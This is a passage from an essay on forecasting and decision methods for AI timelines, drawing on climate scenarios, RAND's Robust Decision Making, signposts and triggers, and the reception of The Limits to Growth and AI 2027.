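Researchers have since tried several times to fill the gap. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2019), in *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely*, used experts' subjective judgements. *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios from probabilistic IAM simulations* compares emissions in the standard scenarios with those in probabilistic runs of models that combine the economy and the climate. The paper argues that planners with limited budgets would benefit from knowing which futures to spend more on preparing for.

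The people who design the official climate scenarios still decline to attach probabilities to them. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, present a new set without probabilities because estimating them takes methodological choices and subjective judgements that researchers do not widely share. Detlef van Vuuren has tried estimating them himself, having co-written the 2019 expert assessment.

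Scenarios without attached probabilities can still depend on judgments about likelihood. Van Vuuren and colleagues require every emissions scenario to be plausible, meaning that its likelihood is not negligible. They expect the highest and lowest scenarios to be less likely than the ones in between, and they dropped the previous highest scenario, SSP5-8.5, as implausible because renewable energy has become cheap and governments have adopted climate policies.

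That old scenario shows what can go wrong without probabilities. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) finds that the path implied by current policies leads to about 1.7°C less warming by 2100 than the old scenario does. Only about 0.7°C of that difference is probably real progress in cutting emissions. The rest is there because the old scenario was never particularly likely. Anyone who treated it as the expected future would have overestimated both the original danger and the progress since.

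*On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) reports that when that scenario was retired, the president of the United States announced that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. People had read the scenario as a forecast even though its developers declined to give probabilities.

Precise probabilities assigned in 2000 might still have been poor, because experts might have missed the fall in the price of solar power and given the high scenarios too much weight. But a rough ranking like the one Van Vuuren and colleagues now offer, with the extremes less likely than the middle, would have helped readers and had little downside. An AI modeller who includes a run with no Automated Coder until 2060, or one with superintelligence next summer, could at least say whether they consider it a serious possibility or included it to test a plan at its limits.

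### Imprecise probabilities

Someone who cannot choose between 25% and 63% could report both as an interval, called an imprecise probability. In betting terms, they would pay at most 25 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens, sell it for no less than 63 cents, and prefer not to trade at prices in between.

Tomassini, Plattner and colleagues (2010) applied the idea to climate scenarios by calculating upper and lower probabilities that each would lead to more than 2°C of warming by 2100. The results do not depend on how likely each scenario is, so they avoid the dispute between Schneider and Nakicenovic. An AI study could likewise report the probability of a takeoff shorter than one year separately for each value of the elasticity of substitution.

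Cooke has several objections to probability intervals. The ends of an interval are precise numbers, so someone who cannot justify 40% may find it no easier to justify 25% and 63%. If two experts give different intervals and nobody has tested either expert, any way of combining the intervals is arbitrary. Intervals also grow quickly in a long calculation. Suppose the chance of an early Automated Coder is between 25% and 63%, and the chance of a fast takeoff after it is between 10% and 50%. The chance of both is then between 2.5% and about 32%, a range too wide for most purposes.

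The first objection is weaker than it looks when the ends of an interval come from something specific. The team got its 25% and 63% from two growth curves that informed people take seriously, so a critic can ask whether either curve belongs in the study. Intervals do widen with each step, which suggests using them for one or two steps rather than a whole chain.

### Reading runs as possibilities

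Possibilists in the philosophy of climate science reject even probability intervals. They argue that scientists don't know enough to give exact probabilities for a quantity like climate sensitivity (how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles), and that policy should rest on the range of possible futures. On this view, the safety team's shortest run shows only that arrival in nine months is possible, provided that the model and its inputs are consistent with what people know. None of the 18 runs would be given a probability.

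Listing the runs as possibilities, without probabilities, suits the way exploratory modellers use them. It also makes it harder to report "a 44% chance" by mistake, since anyone who did so would notice that they had added the probability themselves.

Without probabilities, it is hard to use evidence that makes a future less likely but doesn't rule it out. METR's November estimate of progress at Anthropic is hard to reconcile with a coding uplift of only 1.2 in August, but METR might be wrong. A strict possibilist can only keep or delete the six runs that start from 1.2, and neither seems right. Someone who uses probabilities can cut the runs' weight from a third to a tenth. A possibilist could fairly reply that the tenth has no better basis than the third, but most people would still want to take the evidence into account.

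A range of possible futures without probabilities also gives the team no reason to spend more on preparing for one than for another. The range can show that a plan would fail in some futures, but the team needs at least a rough idea of how likely that failure is to decide whether to pay to prevent it.

### Broad distributions

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) uses probabilities but spreads them over a wide range of years. Ord argues that well-informed people disagree so much about when AI will transform the world that nobody can reasonably be confident in a narrow range. Anyone who is must think it very unlikely that equally capable people are seeing things more clearly. Ord's distribution is for the arrival of AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. It has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from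 3 to 100 years.

Even forecasters known for early dates have broad distributions, as Ord shows with Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would arrive by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord thinks a policymaker who hears "four years" will understand roughly three to five, and will conclude that the forecaster was wrong if the named year passes without such AI.

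The probability distribution over arrival dates matters for planning. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect and that transformative AI has a one in five chance of arriving first. The book therefore keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have, so short timelines shouldn't put off someone who wants to write one.

Some readers replied that most people should still concentrate on early arrival. They argued that work aimed at the next few years is more neglected, easier to target because less will have changed, and more valuable because an early arrival is more dangerous. One of them also thought early dates were more likely than Ord does, and gave an even chance that AI research would be fully automated within five years. They added that work aimed at early arrival usually stays useful if AI comes late, while the reverse is less often true.

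Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from an AI research group, recommends considering both the probability of each timeline and the good that a given strategy could do in it. Suppose the chance of early arrival is 20%, but work aimed at it does three times as much good as work aimed at late arrival. The early case then has a weight of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and the late case 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the early case accounts for about 43% of the total value. A reader who agrees with Ord's probabilities could therefore still choose very different work. In a later interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord agreed that work on short timelines has special advantages, and argued for a balanced portfolio.

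A broad distribution corrects overconfidence, but it is still one curve with exact percentages and depends on judgement as much as a narrow one does. Ord's reason for breadth is also weaker when experts share sources or revise their views in the same direction, because their disagreement then understates the real uncertainty. Mixing their views can also produce a number that nobody believes. If half the experts say 10% and the other half say 80%, the mixture is 45%, and a planner who hears only that number will not learn that the experts disagree about something specific, such as whether staff surveys are reliable.

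### Adjusting the output by hand

AI forecasters mostly publish single probabilities after adjusting their models' results. Lifland made the AI Futures Model's median date for the Automated Coder later by about a year and a half. Halstead subtracted ten percentage points from the model's probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and lowered its probability of one by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Kokotajlo, who used different settings from Lifland's, added one year to the model's estimate of 2029 and widened the distribution in both directions.

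If a probability is a measure of belief, it is legitimate to adjust a model's output. The model is one piece of evidence, and the forecaster is responsible for the final number. Modellers who make such adjustments clearly haven't mistaken their model for the world, so that objection doesn't apply to them.

The objection that the numbers are guesses is correct. No calculation shows that Halstead's correction should be ten points rather than five or twenty. Lifland did have a reason to expect that unknown mistakes would make the true date later. Before *AI 2027* came out, he had chosen a median of 2030 for the superhuman coder when the model gave December 2028, and by late 2025 the later date looked better. That was one case, judged before the outcome was known. If the superhuman coder arrives before 2029, the model's date will have been closer than Lifland's.

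Halstead also made adjustments that are easier to examine than a ten-point cut for unknown unknowns. The model leaves out AI's help in making chips, which could shorten takeoff, so for each run Halstead drew a maximum length for the step from the Automated Coder to AI that matches top experts. The options were two years, five years, ten years and no limit, all equally likely. To allow for unknown delays, Halstead also gave each run a 25% chance of having a minimum length of six months. These numbers are guesses too, but each represents something in the world. A critic who thinks new chip factories take longer than two years to matter can remove the two-year option and see what changes.

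Forecasters should build as much of their judgement as possible into the model runs, and publish the model's figure next to their adjusted one, as the AI Futures Project does. The gap between the two indicates how far the modellers trust their own model.

### Does deep uncertainty make expected value useless?

Some advocates of exploratory modelling in AI governance claim that deep uncertainty makes expected-utility reasoning almost useless. Expected-utility reasoning, the standard method of choosing under uncertainty, involves multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability, adding up the results for each option, and picking the option with the highest total.

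Ord's book illustrates how probabilities can be useful even when people disagree about them. Suppose the book is worth 1 if it has its effect before transformative AI arrives and nothing otherwise, and that Ord could instead do a short project certain to finish in time. If the chance that AI arrives first is one in five, as Ord estimates, the book is worth 0.8. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% would value it at 0.5. If the short project is worth 0.3, both people would choose the book, so they don't need to settle when AI will arrive. If the short project is worth 0.6, they would choose differently, and they can see from the calculation that they need to discuss the probability.

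Lempert and colleagues also reason this way. In one of their examples of a helpful result, one climate policy has a higher expected utility than another under every probability distribution that puts more weight on a climate sensitivity above 3.5°C than below it. They use probabilities to compare the policies without claiming to know which probabilities are right. The exploratory approach that the claim is meant to support therefore relies partly on expected utility.

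The claim has more force in three situations. If the book and the short project are close in value, small changes in a guessed probability reverse the answer, so calculating precisely is pointless. If people disagree about what the outcomes are worth, better probabilities will not settle the matter. If the outcome that matters most is missing from every run, the calculation gives it a weight of zero, even though nobody decided that it should. These are reasons to be careful with the method, and it often takes only a few minutes to check whether small changes in probability reverse the answer.

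### When probabilities earn their place

A modeller should usually attach probabilities to forecasts for the next few months. Chip purchases and time horizons follow trends with years of data behind them, and the outcome will be known soon enough to correct a bad forecaster. A figure such as "80% likely that the next doubling takes between three and five months" is useful because people can act on it and check it.

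It is harder to attach a probability to the Automated Coder arriving within two years. The team has an equation, but estimates of today's gain from AI differ by a factor of 15 or more. Each member could reasonably state a probability under their own name, alongside the results for the other growth curves. A rounded range such as "between a quarter and two thirds" would reflect how much they know better than 46.9% would. A second survey five months later would be a reason to change the weights on the doubling time, and the members' answers should then get closer together.

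Nobody has observed anything comparable to an AI takeoff, and estimates of its length depend heavily on structural choices such as whether researchers can substitute for chips. Probabilities can still be informative within each structure. Averaging across the structures requires a probability that the elasticity of substitution is zero rather than 2.58, and the evidence for choosing that probability is so poor that the average would mostly reflect the judgment of whoever chose it. It is better to report the structures separately and say which seems less likely and why.

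Whether to attach probabilities depends on how they will be used as well as on the evidence. The team doesn't need them to find out where a plan fails, and adding them too early could lead it to ignore a failure that it could cheaply prevent. A funder that divides money among many projects does need them, because it has to decide how much each future is worth preparing for. Lempert and colleagues accept that the conventional approach of settling the probabilities before choosing is probably more useful when there are few ways to hedge against several dangers at once. If the safety team could only start now or never, it would have to judge the odds directly. Since it can also start small and expand later, it can leave the 18 runs unweighted while it tests its plans, and then argue only about the probabilities that would change its choice.

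## Using the results to compare decisions

The safety team knows which of its 18 runs lead to an early Automated Coder, but it still has to decide what to do. Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed a procedure for such choices at RAND, called Robust Decision Making. It starts with the actions people already have in mind and looks for the futures in which each one fails. In the conventional approach, people first agree on how likely each future is and then look for the best action. An action is robust if it does well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures, even if it is seldom the best. People who disagree about the forecast may still agree on a robust action.

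The procedure grew out of arguments at RAND about combat models. In 1982, while a British fleet sailed towards the Falkland Islands, sceptics challenged the models' supporters to predict how the war would go. The supporters declined, saying the models were meant to give insight. The sceptics questioned the value of insight from models whose predictions nobody could trust. A better use of the models would have been to work out which forces Britain should send.

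The procedure has five steps, which people usually repeat several times:

1. List the possible actions, the uncertainties, the model that links them and the measures of success.
2. Run every action in every future in the ensemble.
3. Find the conditions under which each action fails, usually with scenario discovery.
4. Compare the actions under those conditions, and work out how likely the conditions would have to be to change the choice.
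5. Revise the actions, often by adding steps to take only if something happens, and test the new versions.

People should also look for plausible futures that contradict their conclusions. Lempert and a colleague compared a carbon tax with a carbon tax plus subsidies for clean technology in 1,611 futures. The combination did better unless clean technology would have spread easily without help or climate change did little damage. That conclusion rested on varying only six of the model's 30 uncertain inputs, so they used a program to vary the others and search for a plausible future that contradicted it. The program ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none.

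### A water plan in 200 futures

RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) describes how the procedure worked for the Inland Empire Utilities Agency in Southern California. To supply a growing population, the agency planned to use 75% more groundwater by 2025 and to recycle more than six times as much wastewater. Its managers were confident that the plan would work in the past climate, but they had not tested it in a drier one.

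The researchers combined projections from 21 climate models, which suggested that winter rainfall might rise by about 10% but was more likely to fall, by up to 20%. They turned the projections into hundreds of possible sequences of monthly weather. They also varied how quickly the agency finished its projects, how much rain soaked into the ground and what imported water would cost. For each future, they added up the cost of supplying water and covering shortages over 35 years. They counted the plan as a failure if the total was above $3.75 billion, about 20% more than the agency expected to pay.

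The agency's plan failed in nearly 120 of 200 futures with declining rainfall. Scenario discovery showed that high costs were likely when rainfall dropped a lot, climate change cut imports sharply and less rain reached the groundwater basin, all at the same time.

The researchers then tested eight alternatives. Four added measures immediately and made no later changes. In the other four, the agency also tracked its reserves, meaning the gap between available supply and demand. If the five-year average fell below a set level, the agency would save more water and capture more storm water. Adding just this rule to the existing plan cut the failures from about 120 to about 30. Taking all the extra measures at once eliminated almost all the failures.

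The agency had an advantage in that it expected most local measures to cost less than imported water, so acting early would also save money. The main argument against doing everything at once was that it would use up staff time and political goodwill, which the model did not include. The failure counts do not measure how likely failure was, because the researchers had left out every future in which rainfall rose.

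### The safety team's choice

The figures for cost and harm in this part of the example are invented. The safety team can do nothing, run a fast programme that takes 12 months and costs 3, or run a slow one that produces the same safeguards in 24 months and costs 1. If the Automated Coder arrives before the safeguards are ready, the harm is valued at 10 in the same units. The Automated Coder arrives within 12 months in two of the 18 runs, between 12 and 24 months in six, and later in ten.

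| Choice | Cost if it arrives before 12 months | Cost if it arrives between 12 and 24 months | Cost if it arrives later | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast programme | 13 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Slow programme | 11 | 11 | 1 | 8 |
| Nothing | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

Regret is how much worse a choice does in a given future than the best choice for that future. If the Automated Coder arrives after 18 months, the slow programme has a loss of 11 and the fast one has a loss of 3, so choosing the slow one gives a regret of 8. If it arrives after four years, choosing the fast programme gives a regret of 2. The fast programme has the smallest worst-case regret because its loss is never much higher than that of the best choice.

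Minimising the largest regret is only one rule for choosing without probabilities, and other rules lead to different choices here. Minimising the worst-case cost would mean doing nothing, because a programme that finishes too late only adds to the cost. That rule is a poor guide to spending on safeguards because it depends only on the futures in which no choice helps. Picking the option that is best in the most futures would mean choosing the slow programme, which is best in ten of the 18 runs, but this result depends on how many late runs the team happened to include.

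The regret rule has its own weakness because a single extreme run can decide the result. The example also treats an unfinished programme as worthless. But in one of the two earliest runs, the Automated Coder arrives about a week before the fast programme ends, when most of the safeguards would probably be working.

### The odds that would change the choice

The fast programme costs 2 more than the slow one and prevents a loss of 10 only if the Automated Coder arrives between 12 and 24 months. It is therefore the better choice whenever the chance of arrival in that window is above 2 ÷ 10, or one in five. In general, the break-even probability for a choice like this is the extra cost divided by the loss it would prevent.

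The three imaginary members of the team disagreed widely about the chance of arrival within 24 months. The next table shows the chance of arrival between 12 and 24 months for each of the three growth curves, calculated with the same weights.

| | Each doubling takes 10% less time | Constant doubling time | Each doubling takes 20% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 24% | 16% | 6% |
| Middle view | 56% | 41% | 22% |
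| Believer in the staff surveys | 51% | 44% | 45% |

With a constant doubling time, the middle view and the believer almost agree, at 41% and 44%. Their earlier figures, 47% and 80%, differed mainly because they included arrival within 12 months, when neither programme would be ready. The team had been arguing about those earlier figures, which don't show which programme is better.

Seven of the nine figures are above 20%, so the fast programme looks like a good choice for most combinations of person and growth curve. The sceptic prefers the slow programme unless growth speeds up, but would lose little by agreeing to the fast one, since its expected cost with constant doubling is only about half a unit higher on the sceptic's weights. Under the middle view, choosing the slow programme would raise the expected cost by about two units. Nobody on the team has reason to do nothing, which would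 make sense only if the chance of arrival within 12 months were above 70%.

The choice also depends on the invented cost of 10 for being unready. If that cost were 50, the fast programme would be better at any chance above 4%. With constant doubling, even the sceptic would choose the fast programme if the cost were above about 13. The team may therefore need to judge only whether the cost is above or below that figure, without estimating it precisely.

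### Signposts and triggers

A signpost is something planners agree to watch because it could show that their plan needs to change. A trigger is the value at which they act. The water agency's signpost was its five-year average reserve, and its trigger was the minimum level it had set.

A good signpost gives warning early enough for the response to work, with few false alarms or missed threats. The outcome people care about is often a bad signpost. For example, waiting for a great flood before raising a sea wall means acting too late, and great floods are too rare to reveal a trend.

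Suppose the safety team decides to start the fast programme, which takes 12 months, when AI makes programmers ten times as fast. If the Automated Coder arrives at an uplift of 20, the team gets about 11 months' warning if the gain doubles every ten months, and less than four if it doubles every 3.5. Neither is enough. To get 12 months' warning, the team would have to start at an uplift of about 9 if the gain doubles every ten months, 5 if it doubles every five, and 3 if it doubles every 3.5. Anthropic's staff were already reporting an average uplift of 4 in April 2026, so if they were right and the gain doubles every 3.5 months, the team is already too late to get 12 months' warning.

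The speed at which uplift grows is a better signpost than its level, and a second survey after five months would measure that speed. If the team can change pace at any point, and the remaining time and cost are proportional to the work left, it could use the survey in two ways.

It could start slowly and speed up if the survey shows that the gain has at least doubled. The safeguards would then be ready after 14.5 months, at a total cost of 2.6. This works in all but three runs. In the two earliest runs, neither programme can help. In the third, the Automated Coder arrives after 13 months, and the plan costs 12.6 when the fast programme would have cost 3, a regret of 9.6. That is worse than doing nothing.

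Or it could start fast and slow down if the survey shows slow growth, in which case the safeguards would be ready after 19 months and cost 1.8. The delay does no harm, because the Automated Coder takes more than 26 months to arrive in every run with a ten-month doubling time. As long as the survey is right, this plan is never worse than the fast programme. It costs the same in 12 runs and 1.2 less in the other six.

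If the survey shows slow growth and the team slows down, it saves 1.2 but risks losing 10 if the Automated Coder arrives between 12 and 19 months, so slowing down is worthwhile only if the chance of that is below about 12%. Suppose the survey correctly identifies slow growth four times out of five, and wrongly reports it one time in five when growth is faster. For someone with the middle view's weights, a report of slow growth would leave a 14% chance of arrival between 12 and 19 months, so the team should keep going at full speed. If the survey were right nine times out of ten, the chance would be 8% and the team could slow down. A signpost's value therefore depends on its accuracy as well as its timing, and the gap between METR's uplift figures and Anthropic's suggests that four out of five may be optimistic.

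Signposts can be slow to settle a question even when the data are good. The US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states tested plans for the Colorado River in 23,508 futures, using triggers based on the levels of two lakes and the previous five years of flow. Follow-up work found that triggers that fired earlier prevented more shortages but widened the range of possible costs. It also simulated a planner who in 2012 put the chance of a severe decline in the river at 25%, then updated that estimate as flow data came in. In a future where the decline was severe, the planner had ruled out the mild futures by 2040 but still wasn't sure how bad the decline would get. Water managers can tolerate that uncertainty because they have decades to build, but an AI safety team may have only one or two surveys to go on.

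### What exists for AI

Studies of AI have used parts of this procedure, but it is hard to find one that runs a timelines or takeoff model across many futures to compare actions. In 2026, an advocate of exploratory modelling in AI governance suggested that someone build a shared model for policy groups to adapt, or set up a consultancy to run it for them, and knew of nobody doing either. The advocate also warned that groups relying on one model would all miss whatever it left out.

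Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to organise scenarios, as defence planners do when they prepare for an invasion of Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is. They also want forecasters to ask conditional questions. Knowing that an event has a 20% chance of happening doesn't help an official much without an estimate of how that chance would change if the official acted. The AI Futures Model's new option to limit computing power lets users answer one such question.

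The RAND report also suggests triggers for reconsidering the assumptions behind long timelines, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or substantially automating more than half of AI research. If METR's time-horizon trend continues, AI will reach the first of these triggers in the first half of 2027, at least on METR's tidy tasks.

However, the report warns against "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and outgrown tests that were meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. People struggle to choose thresholds in advance, and then they argue about what the thresholds mean. The two positions are compatible if a trigger requires people to reassess their plan but doesn't dictate the response, though reassessing takes time. Language models drafted most of the report, and the researchers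 directed, checked and revised it. Its recommendations are sensible but general, and it doesn't test any of them in a model.

The closest thing to an application is *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, by Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026). They ask what governments should be able to do in an AI crisis, and leave aside which crisis is most likely. British planners ranked pandemic influenza as their top risk from 2008 to 2020, but prepared badly for COVID-19, which people could spread without symptoms.

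The researchers collected 28 scenarios covering loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. To keep one type of crisis from dominating, they chose three yes-or-no questions for each kind of threat, such as whether somebody intended the harm, and looked for scenarios to fit the different combinations of answers. In an American set of 15 scenarios for emergency planning, 12 involved terrorism, which skewed the list of things the government prepared to do.

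They then listed 65 government capabilities, but had time to rate only 13 on whether each would be useful, available in time and irreplaceable in each scenario. Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under most of the decision rules they tried. But when they counted only capabilities that could change the course of a crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while restricting the deployment of AI systems qualified in 32%, the most of any.

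This suggests that governments could agree on some preparations before they agree on how cautious to be. The evidence is weak, as Mengesha and colleagues say, because the ratings are their own judgements and nobody rated any capability more than twice. The method can suggest which capabilities a government should have but not when to start building them, which the timelines models could add.

### When takeoff is too fast for signposts

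Signposts are useful only if people have time to act on them. In 26% of the AI Futures Model's December 2025 runs, superintelligence followed the Automated Coder within a year, so a team that waited for the Automated Coder before starting a 12-month programme would be too late. Sarma and colleagues accept that watching and updating may be unrealistic if AI reaches human level in the late 2020s, because people may have to make the most important decisions before the evidence is available.

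One response is to watch something that changes earlier and check it more often. Sarma and colleagues recommend that AI companies continuously track how much of their own research AI is doing, since annual assessments would be too slow. This would give more warning of the Automated Coder but less information about takeoff, which depends heavily on AI's research taste, and nobody can measure that well yet. The companies also have reasons to keep the best evidence private, as METR found at Anthropic, so outsiders may not see a signpost until it is time to act.

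Agreeing on the response beforehand would save time. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file plans saying what they would do in a given scenario, what would trigger that response and what resources they would commit. They could also put up money that they would lose if they failed to act. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people stopped contributing to a common defence when they did not know where the danger threshold was. Companies might be more willing to act if they could see each other's plans. False alarms would still be a problem, because each one makes people less willing to respond to the next. No government has tried such a registry, so it is hard to know whether companies would file honest plans.

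Another reply is to choose plans that don't depend on the signpost working. The safety team's second plan starts fast, so if the survey doesn't happen, the team finishes the fast programme. The plan that starts slowly needs the survey to succeed, and it fails when growth is fastest. More generally, people can do the slow parts of a response now and leave only the quick parts until the trigger. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that governments decide in advance which institution would lead in each kind of AI crisis, which takes little effort and would be hard to do well during a crisis.

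A government could also try to slow takeoff, for example by limiting computing power. Its analysts could run the AI Futures Model with and without a limit to see how many months the limit would add to takeoff. It would probably add the fewest in the runs that worry them most, because AI in those runs improves its own algorithms quickly even without more chips.

None of these replies helps the safety team if the Automated Coder arrives within 12 months. The team would need a new option, such as an emergency version of the safeguards that takes six months. Suppose this version costs 1 on top of the fast programme and halves the harm from 10 to 5. It would be worth buying if the chance of arrival within 12 months were above one in five. With a constant doubling time, that chance is 1% under the sceptic's weights, 6% under the middle view's and 36% under the believer's. The middle view and the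 believer agree about the fast programme, but only the believer would buy the emergency version, so it now matters whether the staff surveys are right about today's uplift.

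## Reporting the results, and judging someone else's study

The safety team now has to tell its managers what it found. Most managers will remember one thing from the study, probably a date. Readers reduced two famous studies to dates in this way, although the researchers had tried to prevent it.

### *The Limits to Growth*

In 1972 four researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens, published *The Limits to Growth*. The book showed a dozen runs of World3, their computer model linking population, industry, food, pollution and natural resources from 1900 to 2100. In the "standard run", which assumed that past relationships would continue, industry used up the cheap resources and the population fell sharply in the 21st century. When the researchers doubled the resources, pollution caused the collapse instead. Better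 technology delayed it. In the runs without a collapse, the researchers had also stopped population and industry from growing.

*The Limits to Growth* was close to exploratory modelling. It described its work as prediction "only in the most limited sense of the word". It aimed to show which patterns of growth and decline were possible and what would change them, and it left the vertical scales off its graphs so that nobody would read exact numbers from them. But the conclusions at the front of the book were bolder: if trends continued, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years, and the "most probable result" would be a sudden and uncontrollable decline. A reader who stopped there had a conditional forecast and could easily forget the condition.

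Critics found dates elsewhere in the book, in a table of how long known mineral reserves would last if consumption kept growing exponentially. It listed nine years for gold and twenty for oil. In 1989 the journalist Ronald Bailey wrote in *Forbes* that the book had predicted the world would run out of gold by 1981 and oil by 1992. The same table had a column for reserves five times as large, which listed 29 years for gold and 50 for oil, and neither column came from World3.

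Supporters made the opposite mistake. Graham Turner (2008), in *A Comparison of The Limits to Growth with 30 Years of Reality*, found that data from 1970 to 2000 matched the standard run better than the book's more hopeful runs. Gaya Herrington (2021), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, compared newer data with four runs of a later version of World3. The two that fitted best were one that ends in collapse and one in which technology softens the decline. The runs had barely separated by 2020, so the data could not show which was right. *Vice* nevertheless reported in its headline that MIT had predicted society's collapse and that society was on schedule.

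A better criticism concerned the form of the model. In *Models of Doom*, Cole, Freeman and colleagues at the University of Sussex (1973) argued that World3 let population and industry grow exponentially but not the technologies that might keep up with them. When they let resource discovery, recycling and pollution control improve by a small percentage every year, they could postpone the collapse indefinitely. Both sides could then argue about how long technology can keep improving, whereas the argument over gold and 1981 had taught them nothing about the model.

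### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) calls its story one of many possible futures, but also states that its goal is "predictive accuracy". The story is a best guess, told in more detail than anyone could hope to get right, so the study is not purely exploratory.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland said the team wrote roughly what it thought most likely on the big questions, such as when AI would take over AI research. But it had to pick something for the details, and the goals it gave the AI in the story had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. Picking the most likely event at every step would not have made the story realistic either, because it would have left out very strange events. If such an event has a 3% chance of happening each month, there is a 63% chance of at least one in the 33 months from April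 2025 to the end of 2027.

Few readers could have guessed from the title of *AI 2027* alone that the year was the mode, or most likely single year, rather than the median. Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 during the writing, and *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on Astral Codex Ten by co-author Scott Alexander, has the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because changing the story would have been a nuisance. Alexander suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", in which AI moves faster than in about four-fifths of the futures the team had in mind.

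The essay reached a very large audience, including Vice President JD Vance, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Lifland told AXRP that the name helped make readers focus on the date more than the team expected. He thought this was partly good, because many people learned that AI could move quickly. Others fixated on 2027 exactly, or were annoyed to find that it wasn't the team's median. The team wrote two endings partly to avoid seeming more confident than it was. But the endings diverge only in late 2027, after AI has overtaken human researchers, so both give the same early date for that event.

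In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The AI Futures Project listed three errors in this and similar coverage. Some articles implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Some compared the old mode with a new median. Several attributed the forecast on the project's website to Kokotajlo, though a note beside the graphs explained that it used Lifland's settings. The group concluded that the note was not enough and made Kokotajlo's settings the default.

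How far Kokotajlo's forecast for artificial general intelligence moved between April 2025 and January 2026 depends on which figures someone compares:

| Comparison | Change | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|
| Old mode with new mode | 2027 to 2028 or 2029 | One to two years |
| Old median with new median | 2028 to the end of 2030 | About two and a half years |
| Old mode with new median | 2027 to the end of 2030 | About three and a half years |

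Only the first two rows are directly comparable. By April 2026 the forecasts had moved earlier again, and the AI Futures Project subtitled that update "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!"

The modellers contributed to the next oversimplification by giving their November 2026 update a title announcing that the intelligence explosion would probably happen in 2027 after all. In the text, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to outdo top experts at virtually every task would arrive before 2028. Tadepalli quoted that range correctly, then shortened it to a prediction of "superintelligence in 2027". The group defines superintelligence as a more advanced level of AI, whose lead over the best human must be twice the best human's lead over the median human. A newspaper is even more likely to shorten a range this way than a critic who has the numbers.

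A clearer label can help. The AI Futures Project presented its next scenario, *AI 2040*, as "a recommendation, not a prediction", and Axios reported it as a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. But a recommendation is easier to report than a conditional finding, so the safety team should expect more trouble getting its result reported accurately. Its best protection is probably to open with the decision instead of the date, and to put the condition in the same sentence so that anyone who quotes it has to quote both: "Start the fast programme now, unless you think the chance that the Automated Coder arrives between 12 and 24 months from now is below one in five."

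### How exploratory studies go wrong

Careful wording cannot rescue a poor study, and exploration has its own ways of being poor.

A study's ranges may be too narrow for its result to be informative. Suppose the safety team had left out the lowest uplift and the slowest doubling time. All eight remaining runs would have had the Automated Coder arriving within 25 months, and the team could have reported an arrival by September 2028 "under every combination tested". That would have been true but useless, because the omitted values are the ones sceptics believe. The quickest way to spot this fault is to check whether the inputs include the values a well-known dissenter would choose.

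Thousands of runs of one set of equations also test only one theory. This fault shows when every run ends the same way. The Automated Coder arrives in all 54 of the safety team's runs, by early 2038 at the latest, but only because none of the three growth curves levels off. Adding a curve on which uplift stops at tenfold would remove that finding. The Sussex team made a similar change to World3 by altering how technology grows instead of trying more values for the existing inputs.

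Small changes in wording can make a count of runs look like a probability. "Eight of the 18 combinations we chose" becomes "44% of scenarios", then "a 44% chance". A graph that shades the area where most runs fall can mislead in the same way, because readers take darker shading to mean higher probability. Any count of runs, including coverage and density, needs the words "that we chose" beside it.

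Modellers who avoid narrow ranges may produce results so wide that they exclude nothing. The team's 54 runs put the Automated Coder anywhere from nine months to eleven and a half years away. A manager who hears only this learns that the future is uncertain, which they already knew. The team also has to report patterns within that range. For instance, in every run where the gain doubles only every ten months, the slow programme finishes in time. That could change someone's mind about the slow programme.

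Input ranges end up too narrow partly because modellers fear a useless answer. A modeller who sees a spread of eleven years may go back and narrow the inputs until the result looks informative. Anyone judging a study should therefore ask whether the modeller chose the ranges before or after seeing the output.

### When "only exploring" becomes a shield

A tempting way to abuse exploration is to make a claim about the future and, when it fails, reply that it was only a scenario. Some defenders of *The Limits to Growth* say the book was never a prediction when critics bring up the missed dates, but say it was right all along when Turner's comparison comes out well. *AI 2027* has mostly avoided this. It stated that it was aiming for accuracy, and Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared its figures with what had happened. An exploratory study makes no forecast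 to grade, so it needs some other way to be shown wrong.

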